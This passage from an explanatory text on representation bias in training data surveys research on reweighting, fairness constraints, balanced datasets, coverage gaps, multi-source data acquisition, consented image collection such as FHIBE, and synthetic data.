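that is, when it brings the model close enough to the right mix of groups to make up for its cost. They therefore recommend comparing any fairness method with a model trained on suitably weighted data.

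Asiaee and Aryan's demonstration uses 1,000 Adult records with 5% women. Accuracy was 74.8% with ordinary training, 76.2% with a demographic parity constraint and 77.5% with shrinkage weights. The constraint seems to raise accuracy by 1.4 points compared with ordinary training, but lowers it by 1.3 points compared with shrinkage weights. These figures are hard to reconcile with their test of extreme skew, in which ordinary training on 1,000 Adult records with only 1% women reached 82.3%. A less skewed sample of the same size should not do 7.5 points worse, and they do not explain the difference. In the more skewed test, shrinkage gained only 0.1 points over ordinary training, which leaves almost no error for a constraint to offset. The argument is sound, but the size of the effect on real data is uncertain.

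Their larger test on Adult, with women making up 10% of the training data, gives a clearer estimate of how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Adding demographic parity to the shrinkage weights lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5%. Asiaee and Aryan warn against treating such a drop as an argument against fairness constraints, since people often adopt them for the sake of equal treatment and accept some loss of accuracy.

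### Associations that survive balancing

A training set with equal numbers of women and men can still show the women as nurses and the men as executives. A model trained on it would still learn to connect gender with occupation. In an early test, even balancing the numbers of women and men within each occupation did not remove the connection.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained models to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and actions in a similar collection called imSitu. They trained a second program to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the first model's outputs alone, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. To balance the data, they removed pictures until each object or action appeared equally often with women and with men.

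| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed correctly from the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed correctly from the model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Excess over a model with random errors (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
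| Recognition score (mean average precision) | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

Balancing made the true labels almost useless for guessing gender, but the models' outputs still revealed it. Gender was easier to guess from these outputs than from those of a hypothetical model that was equally accurate but made its mistakes at random, and balancing did not shrink this gap. Balancing also removed 73% of the COCO images, and recognition became much worse.

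Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to unlabelled features. Suppose women and men appear equally often in pictures of cooking, but children are common in those pictures and, across the whole dataset, appear more often with women than with men. A model may treat a child as a sign of cooking and then predict cooking too often for women, even though the data are balanced on cooking and gender.

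Their measurement probably exaggerates the excess, because the second program received the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, which contain less detail. On COCO, balancing did reduce the program's success rate at predicting gender by seven points. Wang and colleagues got a better trade-off by training the model to discard information about gender, which cut the excess by 53% to 67% and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

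### Balancing billions of pictures and captions

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale, with more than 150 CLIP-type models, which learn from pictures paired with text. They examined both representation bias, where a group's share of the data is wrong (such as too few women), and association bias, where a group is linked to certain content (such as women appearing mostly as nurses). They point out that earlier methods for fair subset selection deal only with representation bias.

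Their algorithm gives each pair a chance *q* of staying in the dataset. Let *s* be 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let *y* be 1 if it shows a given occupation, and let π be the target share of women. The algorithm looks for values of *q* that make two averages close to zero:

average of *q*(*s* − π) ≈ 0, and average of *q*(*s* − π)*y* ≈ 0 for every occupation.

The first condition gives women the right share overall, and the second gives them the same share within each occupation. The algorithm could meet both while keeping 90% of the data. Gender and occupation were labelled automatically from the pictures and texts, so labelling errors may have left some of the imbalance in place.

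In the test, a trained model received one random picture of a woman and one of a man and chose which was, say, the nurse. An unbiased model would choose each gender half of the time. For the occupation with the largest gap, balancing reduced the gap on FairFace pictures from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, which means the model favoured one gender about 69% of the time before balancing and about 65% after. The gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points on a second set of faces and from 28.4 to 20.5 on ordinary scenes, so most of the association remained on all three sets of pictures.

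The researchers also tried to break indirect links. A model may connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere, so they added conditions for "proxies" such as computers and briefcases. This made the models less likely to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of gender, but it strengthened the links between gender and occupation, probably because the added conditions competed with the original ones. The 29.9-point result comes from a model trained with the proxy conditions, so balancing without them might have done better.

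When a model sees the balanced data also matters. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely corrected the tendency to favour one gender overall. Links between gender and occupation weakened only gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late. A small balanced summary may therefore correct an overall preference for one group, but it is poorly suited to removing stereotypes from a finished model.

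In the first experiments, balancing made models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed pictures of people, who appear in over 40% of the caption test. This drawback disappeared with a newer type of model and stricter filtering of mismatched picture-caption pairs. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, then rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and success at finding the right caption rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

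### Newer results on vision and language models

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) supports the idea that models pick up cues no quota covers. It traces gender associations to the first stage of training and to the part of the model that processes images. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions amplified the pattern but did not create it. The colour pink strengthened associations with women, most likely because the two often appear together in the training images. A sampler that balances gender and occupation would not affect that link.

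Skew can also enter after training, through the worked examples in a user's prompt. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tests this on six models. Examples showing one gender shifted the models' bias towards that gender, mainly by making their results worse for the other. The shift appeared in captions and in the choice of pronouns, but not in answers to questions about a picture. Picking the examples most similar to the new picture did not help, because the selection inherited the gender imbalance of the collection it came from. Standard measures of caption quality did not reflect the shift.

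For text, a programmer can balance the context along with the gender. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small language models trained on a corpus in which every sentence with a gendered word also appears with the gender swapped. The added sentences made the corpus about 59% larger. They clearly curbed the bias that normally grows during training, and with enough training the models' language skills came close to normal. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the swapping. A swapped sentence keeps all its other words, so those words appear equally often with both genders. Dropping pictures cannot do this, because each remaining picture keeps its own background.

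Other cleaning steps may skew the data before rebalancing. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares seven filters that developers use to remove harmful text from web data, and finds that they systematically disadvantage women. It does not test the effect on trained models.

### A constraint that recovers the best model

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a fairness constraint can make up for bad data, even when accuracy is the only goal.

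Suppose an employer has records of 400 people with promising applications, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. In both groups, 70% did well in the job. But the records of 49 of the 70 successful people in B have gone missing, which leaves 21 successes and 30 failures. A model that decides whether to accept promising applicants would make these errors on the surviving records:

| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
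|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both groups | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Accept A and reject B | 90 | 21 | 111 |
| Reject both groups | 210 | 21 | 231 |

Ordinary training picks the second rule, although 70% of the promising applicants in B would do well. Equal opportunity, a fairness constraint that requires the model to accept the same share of the successful people in each group, excludes that rule. Rejecting both groups would cause far too many errors in A, so the constrained model accepts both, which is correct.

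The general condition for missing successes is

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

Here *r* is group B's share of the population, η is the chance that a person's outcome differs from the best model's prediction, and β is the chance that a successful person in B stays in the data. In the example, *r* is 0.25 and both η and β are 0.3. The left side is then 0.28, which is the difference in errors (231 − 120) divided by 400 people. A larger group A makes the condition easier to meet, because its undamaged records then have more influence on training and help the model learn the right rule.

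The result also covers records that wrongly list successes in B as failures, and mixtures of the two faults. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, equal opportunity recovers the best model however severe the faults are, as long as some correctly labelled successes and some failures remain. The employer need not know how many records are missing or wrong. Demographic parity gives no such guarantee, because it compares acceptance rates that the missing records have distorted.

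Weights can fix either fault alone. If the employer knows that success is equally common in both groups, it can raise the weight of B's successes until the shares match. This can fail when both faults occur together. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are qualified, but the data omits 200 of the 300 unqualified people and labels half of the qualified people "unqualified". That leaves 200 records, 50 of them labelled "qualified". This 25% share matches the true one, so the weights change nothing. Half of the qualified people are still mislabelled, and any further mislabelling of them would push training towards rejecting them all.

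Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, equal success rates in the two groups, and a best model that is equally accurate for both. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust.

### Unfairness that remains after adjustment

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same constraint. They study data that exists only because of an earlier decision. For example, a bank learns who repays only from the people it has lent to.

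Suppose each of two groups has 200 creditworthy applicants, half with long credit histories and half with short ones. In the past, the bank lent to all 200 in group A, but in group B it lent to the 100 with long histories and only 25 of those with short ones. A new model approves everyone in B with a long history and nobody with a short one, so it approves 100 of the 125 creditworthy people from B in the bank's data, or 80%. To equalise the approval rates, the bank sets the model to approve 160 of the 200 in A. Among all creditworthy applicants, however, the model approves 80% in A and only 50% in B. It satisfies the fairness constraint only in the bank's data, and it disadvantages the group that the bank treated worse in the past.

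Kallus and Zhou tested this on records of "stop and frisk", the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in each of five racial groups. They then weighted the records to match the city's residents by race and police precinct. The estimated rate stayed at 11% for non-Hispanic white residents but rose to 14% for Black residents, 15% for Black Hispanic residents, 16% for other groups and 20% for white Hispanic residents. A stricter constraint, which also equalised the share of weapon carriers the model missed, narrowed the range to between 15% and 22%.

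Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom the police did not stop, so for those estimates they assumed that residents of a given race and precinct resemble the people of that race whom the police stopped there. That is a strong assumption, because officers presumably stop people who look more suspicious to them than the average resident does. The true rates could therefore be quite different.

The two results differ because they assume different things about who is missing. In Blum and Stangl's model, the chance that a successful member of group B is missing or mislabelled doesn't depend on their other features. The successes that remain are therefore representative of all successes in B, and a model accepts the same share of them as it would of the whole group of successes. In Kallus and Zhou's model, features such as a short credit history affect who gets into the data. The remaining successes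 are then unrepresentative, so a constraint based on them equalises acceptance rates in the data rather than in the population. This is within-group skew again, among the successful members of a group. Kallus and Zhou's assumption is more realistic for most data that comes from earlier decisions, such as loans, bail or arrests, because the people who made those decisions looked at features.

Their remedy is to weight each record by how much more common such people are in the target population than in the data. In the bank's case, each of the 25 people in B with a short history would count four times. The model's approval rate for creditworthy people in B would then be measured as 100 of 200, the correct 50%, and the bank could adjust the model accordingly. The weights require outside information, as did the correction for company size in the executives' portraits. The bank would need the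 applications it refused. The remedy fails if, among people with the same features, the outcome still affects who enters the data, for example because the most reliable borrowers with short histories tend to go to another lender.

### Selecting data when the labels are biased

Some recent methods choose training items by how well they agree with a small, trusted dataset. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses labels that are wrong more often for some groups, as when prejudice leads to a qualified person being marked as unqualified. Balancing the groups would not correct such labels, and could make the damage worse by giving more weight to the group with the most errors.

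The method learns the model and a weight for each training item together, choosing them to fit the weighted training items and also predict the trusted dataset well. An item whose label conflicts with the trusted data tends to lose weight. A further term keeps the average weight near a level the user sets, so the method cannot ignore most of the data.

To keep the largest group from dominating, the method estimates a range of plausible models and weights for each group separately, then pulls these ranges towards a common centre in which every group counts equally. Zhang and colleagues report that it was fairer and more accurate in standard tests than earlier methods of data selection and fair training.

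The method depends on the trusted dataset, whose labels must not be influenced by group membership. For photographs, a few careful raters might be able to produce such a dataset. For hiring or lending, this is much harder because the employer or bank would have to find out how well the people it rejected would have done.

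## Adding data the pool lacks

A pool with 17 pictures of men cannot supply 20, and a pool that shows only people who run large companies cannot supply pictures of people who run small ones. Both gaps require new data. It helps to find out what is missing first, because collecting more of everything mostly adds items the pool already has plenty of.

### Finding the gaps

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines the coverage of a combination of attributes as the number of items in the dataset that match it. A combination need not specify every attribute, so "widowed" and "widowed Hispanic woman" both qualify. The user sets a threshold, and any combination with fewer matching items is uncovered. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold at about 30.

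Suppose a pool has five pictures, all of lighter-skinned people: a young man, a young woman, two older men and an older woman. Skin tone, gender and age have two values each, and any of them can be left open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. With a threshold of one picture, nine are uncovered, from "darker skin" down to "darker-skinned older woman". Listing all nine would be redundant, so Asudeh and colleagues look only for maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered combinations that become covered if any one of their attributes is left open. The only one here is "darker skin". With a threshold of two, young men, young women and older women join the list, because the pool has one picture of each.

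Filling these four gaps separately would take five new pictures. Three are enough if they show a darker-skinned young man, a darker-skinned young woman and a darker-skinned older woman, since each picture helps fill two gaps. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that always adds the kind of item that helps fill the most gaps.

Finding the gaps can also be slow. A dataset of only 20 items with 20 yes-or-no attributes can have 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns (at a threshold of 11), so no method is fast in every case. One of the paper's three search methods finds a maximal pattern by adding attributes to a combination until it is uncovered, then removing attributes for as long as it stays uncovered. The search can then skip every narrower combination, which must also be uncovered, and every broader one, which must be covered.

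Asudeh and colleagues tried this on 6,889 of the COMPAS records of US defendants, using sex, age, race and marital status. At a threshold of ten, every individual value was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times.

They then trained a model on the same four attributes to predict reoffending, leaving out all 100 Hispanic women. It was right for 76% of people overall but for fewer than half of a test group of 20 Hispanic women. Adding the other 80 to the training data in steps of 20 raised accuracy for Hispanic women and left overall accuracy at 76%. The gains slowed after about 40 women, though each person in such a small test group counts for five percentage points. How much a gap lowers accuracy also depends on how much the missing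 group differs from everyone else. When the researchers left out people in the "other races" category, accuracy was 59% for the men in that category and 39% for the women.

A coverage check needs some human judgement. For example, Asudeh and colleagues told their program to ignore defendants under 20 who were not single, because there are so few. With many attributes, there are also far too many gaps to fill. When groups with fewer than 50 members counted as gaps, a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand. Fewer than 40 of these gaps involved two attributes and only one involved a single attribute, so a team can start with those. The check covers only recorded attributes, and it doesn't show whether the 40 Hispanic women in a dataset are typical of Hispanic women.

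### More draws from the same source

If a group makes up a share *p* of a large source, finding one member takes 1/*p* random draws on average, and finding *Q* members takes *Q*/*p*. A team that needs 200 items from a group with a 2% share should therefore expect to make

200 / 0.02 = 10,000 draws,

give or take about 700. It will also collect some 9,800 items from other groups, most of which it may not need.

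Drawing more data fixes a shortage of group members. The group's share of the collected data stays at about 2%, but a sampler can correct that once it has enough members to choose from. Even a perfect random sample of the population can include too few members of a small group. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the case of pregnant people, who might be 5% of the adults in a medical dataset and so provide few examples for a model to learn from.

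Drawing more from the same source does not change the skew within a group. If 67% of the women's portraits in a source show heads of large companies, about 67% of the next thousand women's portraits drawn from it will too.

A small source also runs out of new items. Suppose a website returns one random picture at a time from a collection of 444, of which 44 show men. Finding 20 different men takes about 265 requests on average, because some pictures are repeats. Finding all 44 takes about 1,940.

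### Choosing between sources

Several sources can be compared by the cost of one useful item, which is the price of a draw divided by the group's share of the source. The sources below are invented.

| Source | Price per item | Group's share | Cost per useful item | Expected cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 2% | $50 | $10,000 |
| B | $3 | 10% | $30 | $6,000 |
| C | $12 | 30% | $40 | $8,000 |

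Source B is the best choice for this group, although A has the lowest price and C has the highest share.

When several groups are short, the choice is harder, because a draw meant for one group may produce a member of another. In 2021, Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, in *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration*, proposed a method for this. When the group shares in each source are known, it works as follows:

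1. For each group that is still short, find the source with the lowest cost per useful item.
2. Pick the group for which this lowest cost is highest.
3. Draw one item from that group's best source.
4. Keep the item if its group is still short and the item is new. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until every group has enough.

The method starts with the group that is hardest to fill because the draws made for it tend to fill the other groups too. If the team also needs 200 items from the rest of the population, the roughly 2,000 draws from source B will include about 1,800 of them, so the second group needs no extra draws.

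Nargesian and two colleagues presented this rule as optimal for two groups and sources with equal prices. All three later helped to show that it is not, in *Data distribution tailoring revisited* (Chang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). In their example, a rare group makes up 40% of one source and 10% of another, and the rest of both sources belongs to a common group. To collect one rare item and ten common ones, starting with the rare group takes slightly fewer draws on average than starting with the common group (11.95 against 11.98). With eleven common items, starting with the common group takes fewer (13.01 against 13.06). The team has to draw many common items from the second source anyway, and there is a 69% chance of drawing a rare one while collecting them.

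The difference in this example is tiny, but Chang and colleagues used the insight to improve the method. Their rule multiplies each group's cost per useful item by the number of items still needed, then targets the group with the highest product. They tested it on 18 million US flights, treating 11 airlines as the sources and asking for 100 flights to each of 51 states and territories. The 2021 rule cost less than choosing an airline at random for each draw, and the new rule cost less still. On COMPAS records split into 24 small sources, both rules did worse than random choice if they didn't keep track of repeats, and only slightly better if they did.

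Often the team doesn't know each source's group shares in advance and has to learn them while buying. *Responsible Data Integration* (Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, 2022) describes the 2021 approach as favouring sources that have so far produced many members of rare groups for their price. On the flight data, this did no better than random choice. For practical use, Chang and colleagues recommend sampling every source for a while to estimate the shares, then applying their new rule as if the estimates were exact.

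### Whether a second source repairs within-group skew

A second source can repair within-group skew if its members differ from the pool's in the right direction. Suppose a directory of small businesses has portraits of women executives, only 10% of whom run large companies. Taking 53% of the women from the original pool and 47% from the directory gives

0.53 × 67% + 0.47 × 10% = 40%,

which is the true share. To work out this mix, the team needs to know the true share and the share in each source. The correction also covers only company size, and the women in the directory may be unusual in other ways.

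Choosing sources by cost can make this skew worse. Chang and colleagues warn that their method tends to draw heavily from a few cheap sources, so the combined data may differ a lot from the population. If the cheapest source of women's portraits is a set of annual reports from listed companies, the method will fill the women's places with heads of large companies. Chang and colleagues suggest requiring some diversity among the selected items, which would draw on more sources but cost more.

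Medical data present the same problem. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a case study in intensive care, considers how to improve a model for one group of patients when the only option is to add data from outside sources. Each source has its own distribution. For example, another hospital's patients may be older or sicker than the ones the model will serve. The model may then learn the wrong patterns even from patients in the right group, so a team should test each addition on its own patients before keeping it.

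### Paying people for their pictures

If no existing source has the missing items, a team can ask people for them. Sony's AI researchers did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs for testing computer vision systems for bias. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the project and, unusually, its costs.

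Three companies recruited people around the world to submit pictures of themselves. The companies delivered 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and the researchers published 10,318 of them, showing 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Checking, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, which brings the total to about $74 per published image. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and project managers also worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

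Pictures of objects are much cheaper. *GeoDE* (2023) paid people in different parts of the world to photograph everyday objects, which made it possible to control how many images came from each region. Xiang and colleagues put its cost at $1.08 per image for 61,940 images, not counting researchers' time. Adding these images to training data can improve a model's performance. But even at FHIBE's basic $10.75 per image, a billion pictures of people would cost almost $11 billion, so paid collection is better suited to building test sets and filling small gaps than to training large models.

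FHIBE corrected two faults that a pool can have. Some neglected groups are much better represented, with 44.7% of its images coming from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in the widely used COCO collection. Its labels are also better, because people reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess. The shares do not match the world's population, since Africa has less than a fifth of it, but a test set mainly needs enough images from each group.

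Even in FHIBE, half of the 1,234 groups defined by combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone have nine images or fewer. The dataset has about six images per person, so nine images may show only one or two people.

The better labels helped Xiang and colleagues explain errors. Face verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". The researchers traced this to greater variety in these people's hairstyles. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

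In one test, models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. Among the FHIBE pictures showing most of the body, skin tone made no significant difference. Much of the gap therefore probably came from how people were posed or hidden, which can differ between groups in one collection and not in another. Without pose labels, adding more pictures of either group would not have revealed this.

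Asking for consent can itself skew the data within a group. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and on many tasks models scored higher on it than on pictures from the web. The collection also includes only people who work with such recruiters and are willing to share their faces. Payment may have persuaded some people who would otherwise have refused, but it cannot add people who would refuse any amount.

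### Consent and the burden on small groups

Web scraping collects people's pictures without asking or paying them. FHIBE's participants signed consent forms that covered the use of their biometric data, and they can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. The researchers have promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. This addresses the complaint that data workers are underpaid, although a critic could reply that a large payment makes it harder for a poor person to say no.

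Balanced collection also places a greater burden on small groups. To get equal numbers from a group with 2% of the population and one with 98%, a team has to recruit members of the small group at 49 times the rate of the large one. Teams may ask the same people again for every new dataset. Xiang and colleagues mention a related worry about "hypervisibility", the heavy scrutiny some marginalised groups already face. More face data from such a group could make surveillance systems better at recognising its members.

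The researchers suggest looking for the cause of an error before collecting more data. In face verification, for example, a developer could make the model handle different hairstyles better without recruiting more women. This is sensible when the cause is known, but finding it required a detailed dataset that somebody had to collect first. Members of small groups are also easier to identify from published labels, so the researchers released figures on disability, pregnancy, height and weight only for the dataset as a whole.

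### Generated items

Software can also create the missing items. SMOTE (2002), a technique for tables of data, takes two similar records from the scarce group and creates a new one at a random point between them. Later methods train a generator, a model that produces new items resembling its training data. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an early example, FairGAN, which generates records to make a classifier fairer when real data are limited.

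If the generator learns only from the pool, it can increase a group's numbers but adds no information about the group. Suppose a team has 20 portraits of women and generates 2,000 more from them to estimate the share of women executives who wear suits. The estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, because all the information about women comes from the original 20 portraits. Treating the generated portraits as independent data would wrongly give a standard error of about one point. Any skew within the original portraits also carries over. SMOTE creates new points between existing ones, so it cannot add dimensions. If the men's feature vectors span only 12 dimensions, the new points lie in the same 12, and a P-DPP still cannot select 20 men.

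A generator trained on a wider collection can add people the pool lacks, such as a darker-skinned woman in a job where the pool has none. If outside figures reveal a skew within a group, a user can also correct it by requesting, for example, particular numbers of women from large and small companies. But the generator fills in whatever the user doesn't specify. The language models that Zheng and colleagues tested, for example, made most of their invented chief executives women. A team that used them to add "more executives" to a mostly male pool could end up with the opposite skew.

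Specifying gender and ancestry does not determine the setting, clothes or pose. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP was more likely to label pictures of people of African or Asian ancestry as rural. A generator with the same association would supply the missing group but place too many of its members in rural settings. If the team then used CLIP to check the results, the check might miss this. Xiang and colleagues also criticise existing bias tests that rely on generated pictures, because these miss details of real situations.

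Generated text has worked well in a narrow case, the gender-swapped sentences of *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. A generator has to invent little when it swaps genders, but swapping cannot add facts about women's lives that the original text left out.

Generated items cannot be used for some purposes. The members of a citizens' assembly must be real people, and a page of chief executives that included portraits of invented people would mislead a reader who took it as a description of who holds the job.

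### When generated data feed the next generator

Generated items often end up in later training sets, where a small distortion can grow. Suppose women appear in 27% of the real pictures, and each generator reduces the odds that a picture shows a woman by 20%. About 23% of the first generator's pictures will show women. If each new generator trains only on the output of the last, the share falls to about 11% by the fifth generator.

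Rare types can disappear even without a systematic bias. Suppose a generator reproduces the shares in its training data perfectly, and the next generator trains on 100 of its pictures. A type with a 2% share has a 13% chance (0.98<sup>100</sup>) of being absent from those pictures, in which case later generators cannot bring it back. Larger training sets slow this loss, but they don't correct a generator that favours one group.

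Keeping real data in later training sets limits the damage. In the first example, if half of every later training set consists of real pictures, 27% of them of women, the share of women in the generated pictures levels off at about 20% instead of continuing to fall. Quotas on the training data could hold the share of women at 27% in every round, but the women in the generated pictures could still become more alike, because the quotas apply only to gender. A team that labels generated items can at least exclude them when it measures what the pool contains.
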